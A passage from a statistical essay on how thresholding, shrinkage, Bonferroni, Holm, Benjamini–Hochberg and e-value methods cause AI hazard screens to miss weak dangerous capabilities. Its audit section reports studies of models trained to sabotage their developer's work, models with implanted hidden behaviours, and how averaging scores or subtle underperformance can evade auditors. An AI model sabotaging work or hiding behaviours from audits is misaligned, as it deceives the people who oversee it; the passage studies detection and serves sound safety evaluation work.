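Hard thresholding has nearly the same total error as linear shrinkage (about 20). Linear shrinkage did the most damage to the estimate of the strong capability, whereas hard thresholding estimates that one well and concentrates its error on the weak ones, where the total rises from 5 for the raw estimates to 17.6. On average it keeps only 1.2 of the five weak capabilities, and in about a quarter of screens it keeps none. But it also reduces false alarms (counting only positive estimates) to about 0.1 per screen,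 compared with 1.7 under the 5% test.

The threshold also rises with the number of tests. With 400 tests it would be 3.46, and the method would keep the same weak capability only 7% of the time.

Donoho and Johnstone had a good reason for their choice, which Tibshirani summarises. They compared thresholding with an ideal selector that knows the true effects and keeps each one larger than the standard error. The total squared error of hard thresholding is at most 2 log m + 1 times the sum of σ² and the ideal selector's error. In the suite of forty, the ideal selector would keep all six real capabilities and have an error of 6, so the bound is 8.4 × 7, or about 59. The raw estimates have an error of only 40. The bound is useful when there are thousands of effects and nearly all are zero, but in a suite of this size it does not guarantee any improvement on the raw scores.

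Tibshirani's simulations show that the accuracy of selection depends heavily on the sizes of the effects. In one simulation, all eight predictors had the same small coefficient. Best-subset selection set an average of 5.2 of them to zero, although all eight effects were real, and its median squared error was 9.05, worse than the 6.50 of ordinary least squares. The most accurate version of the lasso removed an average of 2.3 predictors and had an error of 4.87. Ridge regression removed none and had an error of 2.30. In another simulation, only one predictor had an effect, and it was large. Best-subset selection had an error of 0.64 in that case, compared with 3.53 for ridge regression. Selection therefore suits an AI model with one or two large hazards but does badly when a model has many slight ones.

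### Survivors and the winner's curse

A weak capability survives hard thresholding only when chance has raised its estimate. Since the true effect is 2 and the threshold is 2.72, every positive estimate that survives is too high, and the average is 3.3, or 65% above the true effect. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because selecting large estimates favors those that chance has raised. It also inflates the best score from several snapshots of a model. With four equally capable snapshots and independent errors, the best score is on average about one standard error too high.

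Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. They call the overestimate a Type M (magnitude) error, and a significant estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. With 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but it becomes troublesome when power falls below about 50%. In the suite of forty, the weak capabilities that pass the one-sided 5% test have an average estimate of 2.6, a ratio of 1.3. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more exaggeration, and at the universal threshold the ratio is 1.65.

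One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. The standard error was 3.3 points, so an estimate had to exceed about 6.5 points in either direction to be statistically significant. From other research on births, Gelman and Carlin judged that the true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant estimate would on average be 8 times too large and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

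In a hazard screen, an exaggerated estimate errs on the side of alarm, but it can lead evaluators to plan too weak a follow-up test. Suppose they estimate a weak capability's effect at 3.3 when the true effect is 2. A follow-up designed to detect an effect of 3.3 with 80% power could have a standard error of 1.33, but its real power would be only 44%. If they instead repeated the original test with the same threshold, the capability would miss it three times out of four. After a failed follow-up, they might dismiss a real capability as a false alarm.

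The measure has critics. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the original article recommends the calculations quite forcefully. They disagree about how researchers should analyse data, but whichever of them is right, the exaggeration still occurs when evaluators set a reporting threshold.

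Soft thresholding overcorrects, so a surviving weak capability has an average estimate of 0.6, less than a third of its true size, and the estimate for the strong one drops from 5 to 2.3. Analysts sometimes use the lasso only to choose the effects, then estimate the chosen ones again from the same data. With separate tests, this amounts to hard thresholding and brings back the exaggeration. Estimates that correct for the selection step avoid this but have wider intervals.

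### The minimum-signal condition

Some theorems guarantee that the lasso finds exactly the right set of effects, but they assume that no real effect is too weak. Statisticians call this the minimum-signal or beta-min condition. In a simple version for separate tests, if no measurement error is larger than λ, every zero effect ends at zero and every real effect above 2λ survives, because error can lower its estimate by at most λ. When predictors overlap, exact recovery with the lasso also requires that the irrelevant predictors not be too closely correlated with the relevant ones.

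With the universal threshold, 2λ is 5.4, which is larger than even the strong capability's effect. That bound is conservative, since thresholding would keep all six real capabilities 95% of the time if each had an effect of about 5.1. With their actual effects, thresholding finds exactly the right set in fewer than one screen in a thousand.

Evaluators cannot check the condition from their results, because a capability that violates it looks like noise. They also have some reason to expect violations, because if a capability grows gradually from one model to the next, it will be weak for a while before it is strong. A warning would be most useful during that period.

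Within a single test, the remedy is to collect more data. With four times as many trials, a weak capability would be 4 standard errors from zero, and its chance of being kept would rise from 24% to 90%.

### Perfect selection in large samples

Some selection methods use a threshold that, measured in standard errors, rises slowly enough as data accumulate that false alarms disappear but any nonzero effect of fixed size is eventually kept. In the limit, such a method identifies exactly which effects are zero and estimates the rest as accurately as if those zeros had been known beforehand. Fan and Li (2001) named this the oracle property.

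*Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) argues that the oracle property gives a misleading picture of how these methods perform on real data. Hodges' estimator, the classic example in the title, takes the average of n measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and replaces it with zero unless it is further than n^(−1/4) from zero. With 100 measurements the threshold is 0.32, or about 3 standard errors. With 10,000 it is 0.1, or 10 standard errors. A true effect of 0.05 would then be 5 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary 5% test would almost never miss it, but Hodges' estimator would set it to zero nearly every time.

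Leeb and Pötscher prove that there is no limit to the worst error, measured in standard errors, of any method that sets zero effects to zero with a probability approaching 1 as the data grow. If a true effect is always s standard errors from zero, its data overlap so much with the data from a zero effect that any result that becomes vanishingly rare in one case must do so in the other. Keeping a zero effect becomes vanishingly rare, so keeping this effect does too. With enough data, the method almost always returns zero and is wrong by s standard errors. This is true however large s is, whereas the typical error of the raw average is always one standard error.

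The theorem does not apply directly to the universal threshold in a suite of fixed size, because the threshold stays at 2.72 standard errors however many trials the evaluators run. The worst case is therefore bounded. For an effect of about 2.65 standard errors, just under the threshold, the expected squared error of hard thresholding is 4.2 times that of the raw estimate. But a developer that raised its threshold whenever it ran more trials, until false alarms almost disappeared, would get closer to the situation in the theorem.

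Leeb and Pötscher repeated a simulation that Fan and Li had used to promote SCAD, a relative of the lasso. Fan and Li had tested only one set of true coefficients, which happened to favour their method. When Leeb and Pötscher varied the coefficients, SCAD sometimes did worse than least squares. When SCAD was tuned to set zero effects exactly to zero, its worst-case performance relative to least squares got worse as the sample grew. Anyone validating a screen with planted capabilities could make the same mistake by planting only conspicuous ones.

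The default can be a value other than zero. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) shows similar erratic behaviour around whatever value an estimator of this type uses as its default. So if evaluators assume that a new model scores the same as its predecessor unless the difference is large, they will tend to miss small increases.

### Sparse Bayesian priors

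Bayesian statisticians can express the belief that most effects are zero without discarding every estimate below a cutoff. A spike-and-slab prior gives each effect some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a wide distribution (the slab). For the suite of forty, suppose the evaluators know that 15% of the effects are real and use a normal slab centred on zero with a variance of 7.5, the average squared size of the real effects. A raw estimate of 2 then has a 26% probability of reflecting a real capability, compared with 52% if they also knew the exact sizes of the real effects. If the evaluators report every effect that is more likely real than not, the cutoff is 2.52 and they detect a weak capability 30% of the time, slightly more often than with the universal threshold.

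This approach lets evaluators publish the 26% chance of a serious hazard, which thresholding would discard. A chance that high may well justify a follow-up test.

The horseshoe prior replaces the spike with a smooth peak. It gives each effect a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation is the product of two numbers. One is shared by all the effects and shrinks them towards zero. The other is specific to each effect and has a heavy-tailed distribution, so a large effect can avoid this shrinkage. *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe* (van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2016) examines how often the resulting 95% credible intervals contain the true effects.

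They proved that whether an interval contains the true effect depends on the effect's size. As the number of effects grows, nearly all the intervals for very small and for large effects contain the truth if widened by a suitable factor. For intermediate effects, the probability that an interval contains the truth goes to zero, and widening by any fixed factor does not help, because the prior pulls the estimates too close to zero and makes the intervals too short. If evaluators report an effect only when its interval excludes zero, they keep the share of false alarms low and find nearly all the large effects, but they miss nearly all the small and intermediate ones.

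Van der Pas and colleagues simulated a single dataset with 200 effects, of which five had a true value of 7, five had a true value of 1.5 and the rest were zero. The intervals covered all the large effects and all the zeros, but only two of the five intermediate effects. In total, 197 of the 200 intervals (98.5%) were correct, so average coverage would not have revealed the problem. In a larger simulation with 500 repetitions, they again found that coverage was nearly perfect for zeros and improved with size for real effects.

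With forty effects, the theorem for unknown sparsity guarantees coverage only for those above 2.72, the universal threshold, so the guarantee excludes the weak capabilities. The theorem is about very large numbers of effects, so it can't be used to work out how often the intervals would miss in a suite this small.

No software can produce intervals that both become shorter when most effects are zero and stay reliable for every possible effect. *Contributed Discussion to Uncertainty Quantification for the Horseshoe* (2017) states that some signals "must be permanently excluded". Ordinary intervals around the raw estimates are reliable for all signals, but they are wide. Van der Pas and colleagues consider that a serious drawback and think it may be reasonable to give up some coverage. Their judgement suits problems in which all errors matter about equally. In a hazard screen, giving up coverage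 makes the intervals less reliable for real capabilities that are easy to overlook, so the wide intervals may be worth using.

### Selection in AI audits

AI evaluators commonly select more simply, by reading only the highest-scoring results. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), an auditor model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. Researchers then filter the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team and includes more than 170 starting scenarios.

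This procedure is milder than hard thresholding, because a person examines the transcripts that pass the filter and the low-scoring ones remain available. In one test it did better than averaging. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and gave them to a human auditor along with two benign ones. The automated tool produced about 2,100 transcripts, average scores and a written summary for each model. The averages and summaries exposed only one saboteur. The auditor identified all three within two hours, largely by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and cleared both benign models.

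Scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the few clear cases. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which raised the baseline for comparison. Treutlein and colleagues say that the average scores would have revealed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones.

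Whether to average all the scores or select the highest depends on how the hazard is spread across transcripts. Suppose each of two models has 2,100 transcripts, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. If one model commits blatant sabotage in ten transcripts, each scoring 6 points higher than it otherwise would, its average rises by 0.03, less than the standard error of the difference between the models. Those ten transcripts would still rank at the top. If instead the model does slightly worse work in every transcript, adding 0.2 points to each score, the averages differ by more than six standard errors, but the top transcripts look ordinary and an auditor who read only those could easily miss the problem. Treutlein and colleagues tested only overt sabotage, and they name subtle underperformance as a harder case for future work.

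Researchers also select by effect size when they test auditing methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours and found that audit success varied greatly with the training technique. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on models from this collection. The researchers first checked 13 models and kept those that showed the hidden behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts. They also required the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference from an ordinary model to be above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the method worked on all seven. The researchers had registered these criteria in advance and reasonably wanted a clean test. But the criteria excluded models with weak effects, so the result doesn't show how well the method would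 work on weaker behaviours.

Audits also miss real behaviours because they fail to elicit them. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) improved on an existing automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and found harmful behaviours in more models than earlier results had suggested. The earlier auditor missed these behaviours because it relied on random sampling, which seldom produces rare ones.

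There appears to be no documented case in which thresholding, the lasso or a top-score filter removed a real hazard from the evaluation of a released model. The closest case is the planted sabotage that Anthropic's automated summaries omitted, but a person caught it. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, since outsiders could recognise such a miss only if the developer also published the low scores or the capability later caused harm.

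## What do corrections for multiple tests cost in missed detections?

The universal threshold rises with the size of a suite because more tests make a high score more likely to occur by chance. Corrections for multiple tests also require higher scores for this reason, but each one keeps a particular rate of false alarms below a chosen level. In the suite of forty, the uncorrected 5% test produces at least one false alarm in 83% of screens. Every correction lowers that figure but also makes weak capabilities easier to miss.

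### Bonferroni and Holm

These corrections use each test's p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a whole set of tests. To keep this rate at or below a level α, evaluators using the Bonferroni correction report a capability only if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so m tests at level α/m have a familywise error rate of at most α.

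For forty tests at the 5% level, the p-value limit for each test is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. An estimate must be at least 3.02 standard errors above zero instead of 1.645. The power to detect a weak capability falls from 0.64 to Φ(2 − 3.02) = 0.15, and the evaluators miss all five weak capabilities in 0.85^5, or 44%, of screens. They still find the strong one 98% of the time. In return, the average number of false alarms falls from 1.7 to 0.04.

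Statisticians sometimes multiply each p-value by the number of tests, m, instead of dividing the significance threshold by m. Both methods find the same results significant. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) multiplies the p-values for ten patient characteristics in a trial of a cancer drug and deliberately does not cap the products at 1. The largest is 9.08, which can't be a probability but can be read as the number of results at least as extreme that chance alone would produce, on average, in ten tests.

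According to the online notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), one reason the Bonferroni correction is so strict is that it adds up the probabilities of false alarms as if no two ever happened together. This hardly matters for independent tests, since the exact limit for each of forty tests would be 0.00128 instead of 0.00125. It matters more when tests share a source of error. If one faulty scoring script affects twenty cyber tests, their false alarms will tend to happen together, so the true familywise error rate may be well below 5% and the evaluators lose statistical power unnecessarily.

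The second reason is that the familywise error rate makes no distinction between one false alarm and ten. The notebook's example is brain imaging, where researchers may test about 16,000 small regions for activity. Wrongly marking one or two regions as active does little harm there, so it makes no sense to miss most of the faint but real activity to avoid such errors.

In 1979 Sture Holm published a correction that has the same guarantee and never reports fewer effects. The evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. They report every capability before that point. Suppose the model lacks m₀ of the m capabilities. Every capability reported before the first false alarm is real, so there are at most m − m₀ of them, and the limit at the first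 false alarm is at most α/m₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the p-values for the m₀ absent capabilities to be at or below α/m₀, which happens with probability at most α.

Holm's method helps most when a model has many strong capabilities. If 30 of the 40 were strong, the limit for the rest would relax to about 0.05/10, and a weak capability would have a 28% chance of detection. The actual suite has only one strong capability, and reporting it relaxes the next limit only to 0.05/39. This raises the chance of detecting a weak capability from 15.3% to about 15.5%.

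### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported, with the share counted as zero when no effects are reported. To keep this rate at or below α, evaluators again sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They find the last position c at which the p-value is at most c × α/m, then report that capability and every one before it.

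Suppose a small suite of ten tests gives the p-values below, and α is 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 throughout.

| Position | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Methods that report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg, uncorrected |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg, uncorrected |
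| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg, uncorrected |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg, uncorrected |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | uncorrected |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

The fifth p-value, 0.024, is the last one within its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, so the procedure reports five capabilities. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its limit of 0.015, because later p-values are within theirs. Bonferroni reports one capability, Holm two, and the uncorrected test six.

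The guarantee holds if the p-values of the absent capabilities are independent. If the tests may depend on each other in any way, evaluators can keep it by dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For forty tests that sum is 4.28, so an α of 5% becomes 1.2% and much of the gain over Bonferroni disappears.

In the suite of forty, with independent errors, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Chance of detecting a weak capability | Average false alarms |
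|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 5% test | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 20% | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | about 0.37 | about 0.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | about 0.26 | about 0.15 |
| Holm at 5% | 0.155 | 0.04 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.153 | 0.04 |

The procedure gains little over Bonferroni at 5% because few of the forty effects are large. Its limits relax only as more capabilities pass, and weak ones seldom pass early enough to relax the limits for other weak ones. The choice of level matters more than the choice between Holm and Bonferroni, and it has no conventional value like the 5% used for a single test.

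### Missed detections under a false discovery limit

In *Operating characteristics and extensions of the false discovery rate procedure* (2002), Christopher Genovese and Larry Wasserman introduced a matching measure for misses. The false non-discovery rate is the expected share of real effects among those that the evaluators leave out of the report. Their slides *A Large-Sample Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (2002) give approximate formulas for both rates when there are many tests. Let a be the share of effects that are real, t the largest p-value that counts as a discovery, F(t) the chance that a real effect's p-value is at most t, and G(t) the share of all p-values that are at most t. Then

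false discovery rate ≈ (1 − a) × t / G(t)

false non-discovery rate ≈ a × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − G(t)).

Limiting the false discovery rate places no useful limit on the false non-discovery rate. A report that lists nothing has a false discovery rate of zero, but its false non-discovery rate is a, the share of capabilities that are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can come close to this. Suppose 30 of 40 capabilities are real, each with a true effect of only 0.5. At the 5% level, the procedure would have a false discovery rate of 1.25%, but it would usually report no capabilities, so about 75% of the unreported ones would be real.

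That last figure is below 5% because, with independent tests, the procedure's true false discovery rate is (1 − a) × α. Genovese and Wasserman point out that the procedure is therefore stricter than necessary and does not, in general, minimise the false non-discovery rate. They propose estimating a from the data and relaxing the limits accordingly. In the suite of forty, where 15% of the capabilities are real, this would raise the nominal level only from 5% to 5.9%.

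Craiu and Sun (2008), in *Choosing the Lesser Evil*, object that the false non-discovery rate can look reassuringly low even when a screen has missed most of the real effects. With Bonferroni in the suite of forty, about 4.3 of the 38 unreported capabilities are real, a rate of 11%, but the screen has missed about 71% of the six real capabilities. Adding tests for things the model obviously cannot do would lower the 11% without detecting any more real capabilities. They prefer the non-discovery rate, the expected share of real effects that go unreported (one minus average power), and this is surely the more useful number for a safety screen.

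Craiu and Sun use an invented example of 1,000 tests, 100 of which have real effects, to show how a stricter correction misses more of them. At a false discovery rate of 5%, a researcher might report 20 effects, one of them false, and miss 81 real ones. At 10%, the researcher might report 80, eight of them false, and miss 28. Craiu and Sun found a similar pattern in data on the activity of 3,170 genes. Raising the false discovery rate from 10% to 20% increased the number of reported genes from 317 to 729 and lowered the estimated non-discovery rate, the share of real effects missed, from 73% to 45%. By those estimates, the change added about 300 real discoveries and 115 false ones. Estimating the non-discovery rate requires an estimate of how many effects are real, and that estimate is poor when the real effects are weak.

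### Which tests count as one family?

Every correction depends on the number of tests, m, so someone has to decide which tests to count together. Suppose an estimate is 2.6 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of 0.0047. If all forty tests form one family, the Bonferroni limit is 0.00125 and the developer doesn't report the capability. If the developer treats five hazard areas of eight tests each as separate families, the limit is 0.00625 and the developer reports it. But each area is then allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one across the suite can be as high as 25%. If the developer instead corrects across ten models, the family has 400 tests and a weak capability has a 5% chance of detection.

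*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, says the method's main weakness is that the interpretation of one finding depends on how many other tests the researchers ran. This gives a developer that would prefer a clean report an incentive to add easy tests for capabilities the model lacks. The added tests make the suite look more thorough, but they also mean that every other test in it needs stronger evidence to report a capability.

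The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has this weakness too, and it can also fail in the opposite direction. If the developer adds ten tests for capabilities that every recent model plainly has, all ten will pass. Those ten and the strong capability would take the first 11 of 50 positions, so the next strongest result, in position 12, would face a limit of 0.012, compared with 0.0025 in the original suite. Marginal results could enter the report because the added tests had raised the limit. The false discovery rate for the whole list would still be controlled, but most of the errors would fall among the new and uncertain findings that readers care about.

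Some statisticians conclude from all this that the choice of family is arbitrary. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reply that the purpose of the analysis determines the family. Searching for leads calls for a different adjustment than estimating many effects accurately. They also warn against putting unlike things into one family. In a study of workplace chemicals, for example, the effects of age and sex do not belong with those of the chemicals.

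By that reasoning, general skill benchmarks do not belong in a family of hazard tests. Using a separate family for each area makes sense if one positive result would trigger safeguards for the whole area, because a single false alarm would then trigger them all unnecessarily. The developer should also choose the family before seeing the scores, since otherwise it can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

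### Automated searches for behaviours

The problem changes when evaluators don't start from a fixed list. A language model can now act as a search agent that generates hypotheses about another model, queries it and reports the findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how often such reports are wrong and introduces a procedure to limit the errors.

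They define a behaviour by a null hypothesis that it is absent, and they count rejecting that hypothesis as a discovery. In one of their examples, the null hypothesis is that at most a fifth of a model's summaries of a famous novel are longer than 100 words. The definition separates a pattern, which predicts what the model will do with a type of input, from a single striking transcript. A search procedure has a fixed budget of queries and returns a list of rejected hypotheses.

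The team ran two text tasks and three image tasks. In the text tasks, agents looked for dishes whose recipes were longer in French than in English, and for topics on which a model avoids hedging words. In the image tasks, they looked for scenes in which a model favours cats of one colour, activities it shows people doing right-handed, and patterns it can or cannot mirror across a vertical line. Nobody has a complete list of any model's behaviours, so the researchers checked each reported discovery with 100 fresh queries. A false discovery's new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false discoveries will have new p-values above 0.5. The team's main estimate of the false discovery rate is therefore twice the share of all new p-values above 0.5.

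None of the five search methods tested, all taken from earlier work, included a statistical test. The simplest prompts the target model to describe its own behaviour, and the most elaborate runs several rounds of queries while keeping a research log. Their false discovery rates, averaged over the tasks, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. For example, one agent claimed that an image model was unreliable at mirroring repeated stripes, but the claim failed the check.

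#### E-values and e-BH

Madras and colleagues use e-values, an alternative to p-values, to reduce these errors. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ending with $20 or more.

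A p-value p becomes an e-value through the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where the researchers choose κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. Evaluators can also multiply e-values from successive batches of fresh queries, so two such batches give 25. They may look at the total and then decide whether to run another batch, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

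The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea to e-values. It sorts them from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α,

where K is the number of hypotheses, or an upper limit on it fixed in advance. It then reports the top k. The guarantee holds however the hypotheses depend on each other, which suits a search in which an agent may propose ten versions of the same idea.

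That protection makes weak capabilities harder to detect. With K = 40 and α = 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of 400, and two discoveries need 200 each. In the suite of forty, the strong capability would pass easily, so a weak one would usually need 200. With κ = 0.1, an e-value of 200 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0002, which a weak capability reaches 6% of the time. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the same level detects it about 37% of the time. Madras and colleagues use a boosted version that recovers some of the lost detections when the distribution of e-values under the null hypothesis is known.

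They added e-BH to all five search methods, using half the budget to find hypotheses and half to test them on new queries. The false discovery rates fell to around the 10% target, although the rate for self-report remained at 19% on the image tasks. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same total budget. Part of this drop comes from using half the queries for testing, so the stricter standard of evidence does not account for all of it.

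#### DISCO

Part of the remaining loss comes from fixing K in advance. An agent with a budget for 40 hypotheses may test only 10, because each needed several batches, but e-BH would still demand four times the evidence that 10 hypotheses require. The paper's own algorithm, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. It repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one it has already started testing.
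2. It sends the target model a batch of queries and computes a p-value from the answers.
3. It converts the p-value and multiplies the result into that hypothesis's running e-value.
4. It stops testing the hypothesis if the running e-value reaches a maximum (50 in the main experiments) or after a set number of batches (three).

Finally, DISCO applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested. This would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the results influence how many hypotheses the agent tests. DISCO therefore restricts what the agent sees when it chooses the next hypothesis. It sees only which of a few broad ranges each running e-value falls into, and none of the target model's answers. (A second version shows exact values but pays for them with a looser bound.) The basic bound is

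false discovery rate ≤ α × A + K_max × P,

where A is the largest expected e-value of an absent behaviour that never reaches the maximum, P is the chance that an absent behaviour does reach it, and K_max is the most hypotheses the budget allows. The researchers compute A and P by simulation and adjust α so that the total stays at the target. A tighter bound, computed after the run, held with a probability of about 97% in the experiments.

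DISCO made more true discoveries than the other procedures that control the false discovery rate. The table gives averages per run, with a 10% target for the methods that have one.

| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated false discovery rate, text / images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-log agent, no testing | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
| Research-log agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
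| Same search as DISCO, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Each hypothesis tested at 10%, no correction for their number | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

DISCO's estimated error rate of about 1% is far below its 10% target, which suggests that it still requires more evidence than necessary. On the mirror-image task, it averaged about one true discovery, compared with 2.3 for the research-log agent without any testing, although 41% of that agent's claims were false. Each batch used 50 of the 400 queries in that task, so DISCO had only eight batches.

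Nobody knows how many real behaviours DISCO missed, because the tasks have no list of true behaviours to compare with. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number of true discoveries as a substitute for power. They also planted behaviours in a simulation without language models, where DISCO found more of them than the version with K fixed in advance. Both found only a small share because they had made the behaviours sparse and hard to find.

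DISCO's stopping rules can also discard real but weak behaviours. In the language-model experiments, the agent abandoned any hypothesis whose running e-value fell below 0.99. With κ = 0.5, that happens after the first batch whenever the p-value is above about 0.26. A real behaviour whose effect is one standard error per batch would be dropped at that point more than a third of the time. Early stopping frees queries for more promising hypotheses and leaves the false discovery guarantee intact, but there is no guarantee on how many real behaviours it drops.

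All five tasks concern harmless behaviour, and the same agents both made and checked the discoveries. A pattern confirmed on prompts generated one way may not hold when prompts are generated differently. The method has not yet been tested on a capability that a model was trained to refuse or hide.

### The dispute over correcting at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against any routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He pointed out that the chance of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis at the 5% level is 5%, whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. More tests lead to more errors only because there are more statements that can be wrong. He compared correction to an insurance policy against false alarms that causes researchers to miss real effects. He also thought that the usual justification assumes chance is the first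 explanation for everything, whereas empirical science starts from the premise that nature follows regular laws. In his view, researchers should follow up leads that may prove wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings.

His point about a single hypothesis is correct, but readers of a system card see a list of capabilities and want to know how much of it to believe. In the suite of forty, 29% of the capabilities reported by the uncorrected test are false alarms. If the suite grew to 400 tests and the model still had only six real capabilities, the report would list about 20 false alarms and four real capabilities. The same problem occurs in brain imaging. Craig Bennett and colleagues (2010) showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain activity when they did not correct for the number of regions tested.

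Other fields have faced the same problem. *Genomics, Prior Probability, and Statistical Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* warns that uncorrected tests on thousands of genes produce many discoveries that nobody can reproduce, but that controlling the familywise error rate can greatly reduce power. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001), a review by two German institutes of medical statistics, criticized biomedical researchers for using corrections too seldom.

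Andrew Frane has defended Bonferroni against Rothman and later critics. One critic compared the correction to a doctor who orders twenty laboratory tests and learns only that some results are abnormal. Frane replies that this describes a single overall test, whereas Bonferroni tests each hypothesis separately. Its limit on the chance of any false positive also holds when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so it does not require assuming that every apparent effect is due to chance. This answers the objection to Bonferroni's logic, but the correction still reduces statistical power.

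In *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021), Sander Greenland rejects both always and never adjusting for multiple tests. He argues that the right adjustment is extremely sensitive to how harmful each kind of error is, so people with different stakes will inevitably disagree about it, and no statistical rule can resolve the disagreement unless those harms are stated. Greenland and Hofman had earlier written that Bonferroni correction is justified only if everyone affected agrees that real effects are very unlikely and that false alarms are so much more harmful than misses that a power of a few percent is acceptable. Yet they also call it wildly impractical to do without adjustment in large-scale searches, and they recommend hierarchical models for most problems between these two cases.

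Few people would accept Bonferroni's conditions for a screen of dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats also corrected for its number of comparisons. In the suite of forty, switching from the uncorrected test to Bonferroni prevents about 1.7 false alarms and causes about 2.5 more misses. The correction is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least one and a half times as harmful as a miss. A false alarm may lead to some days of follow-up tests or an unnecessary restriction on users, while a miss may leave a hazardous model without safeguards.

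The balance is less clear for automated searches. In DeepMind's language-model experiments, testing each hypothesis without correcting for the number of tests gave almost as few false discoveries as DISCO, and slightly more true ones on text tasks. Madras and colleagues suggest that this may be good enough when nobody needs a guarantee. But in their simulation, where real behaviours were rare, the same approach exceeded the permitted false discovery rate at every level they tried. The difference is apparently that the agents in the language-model tasks were good at proposing behaviours that existed. An agent that searches for rare hazards may succeed much less often, and a larger share of its reported findings would then be false alarms.

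## What does a suite with no positive results show?

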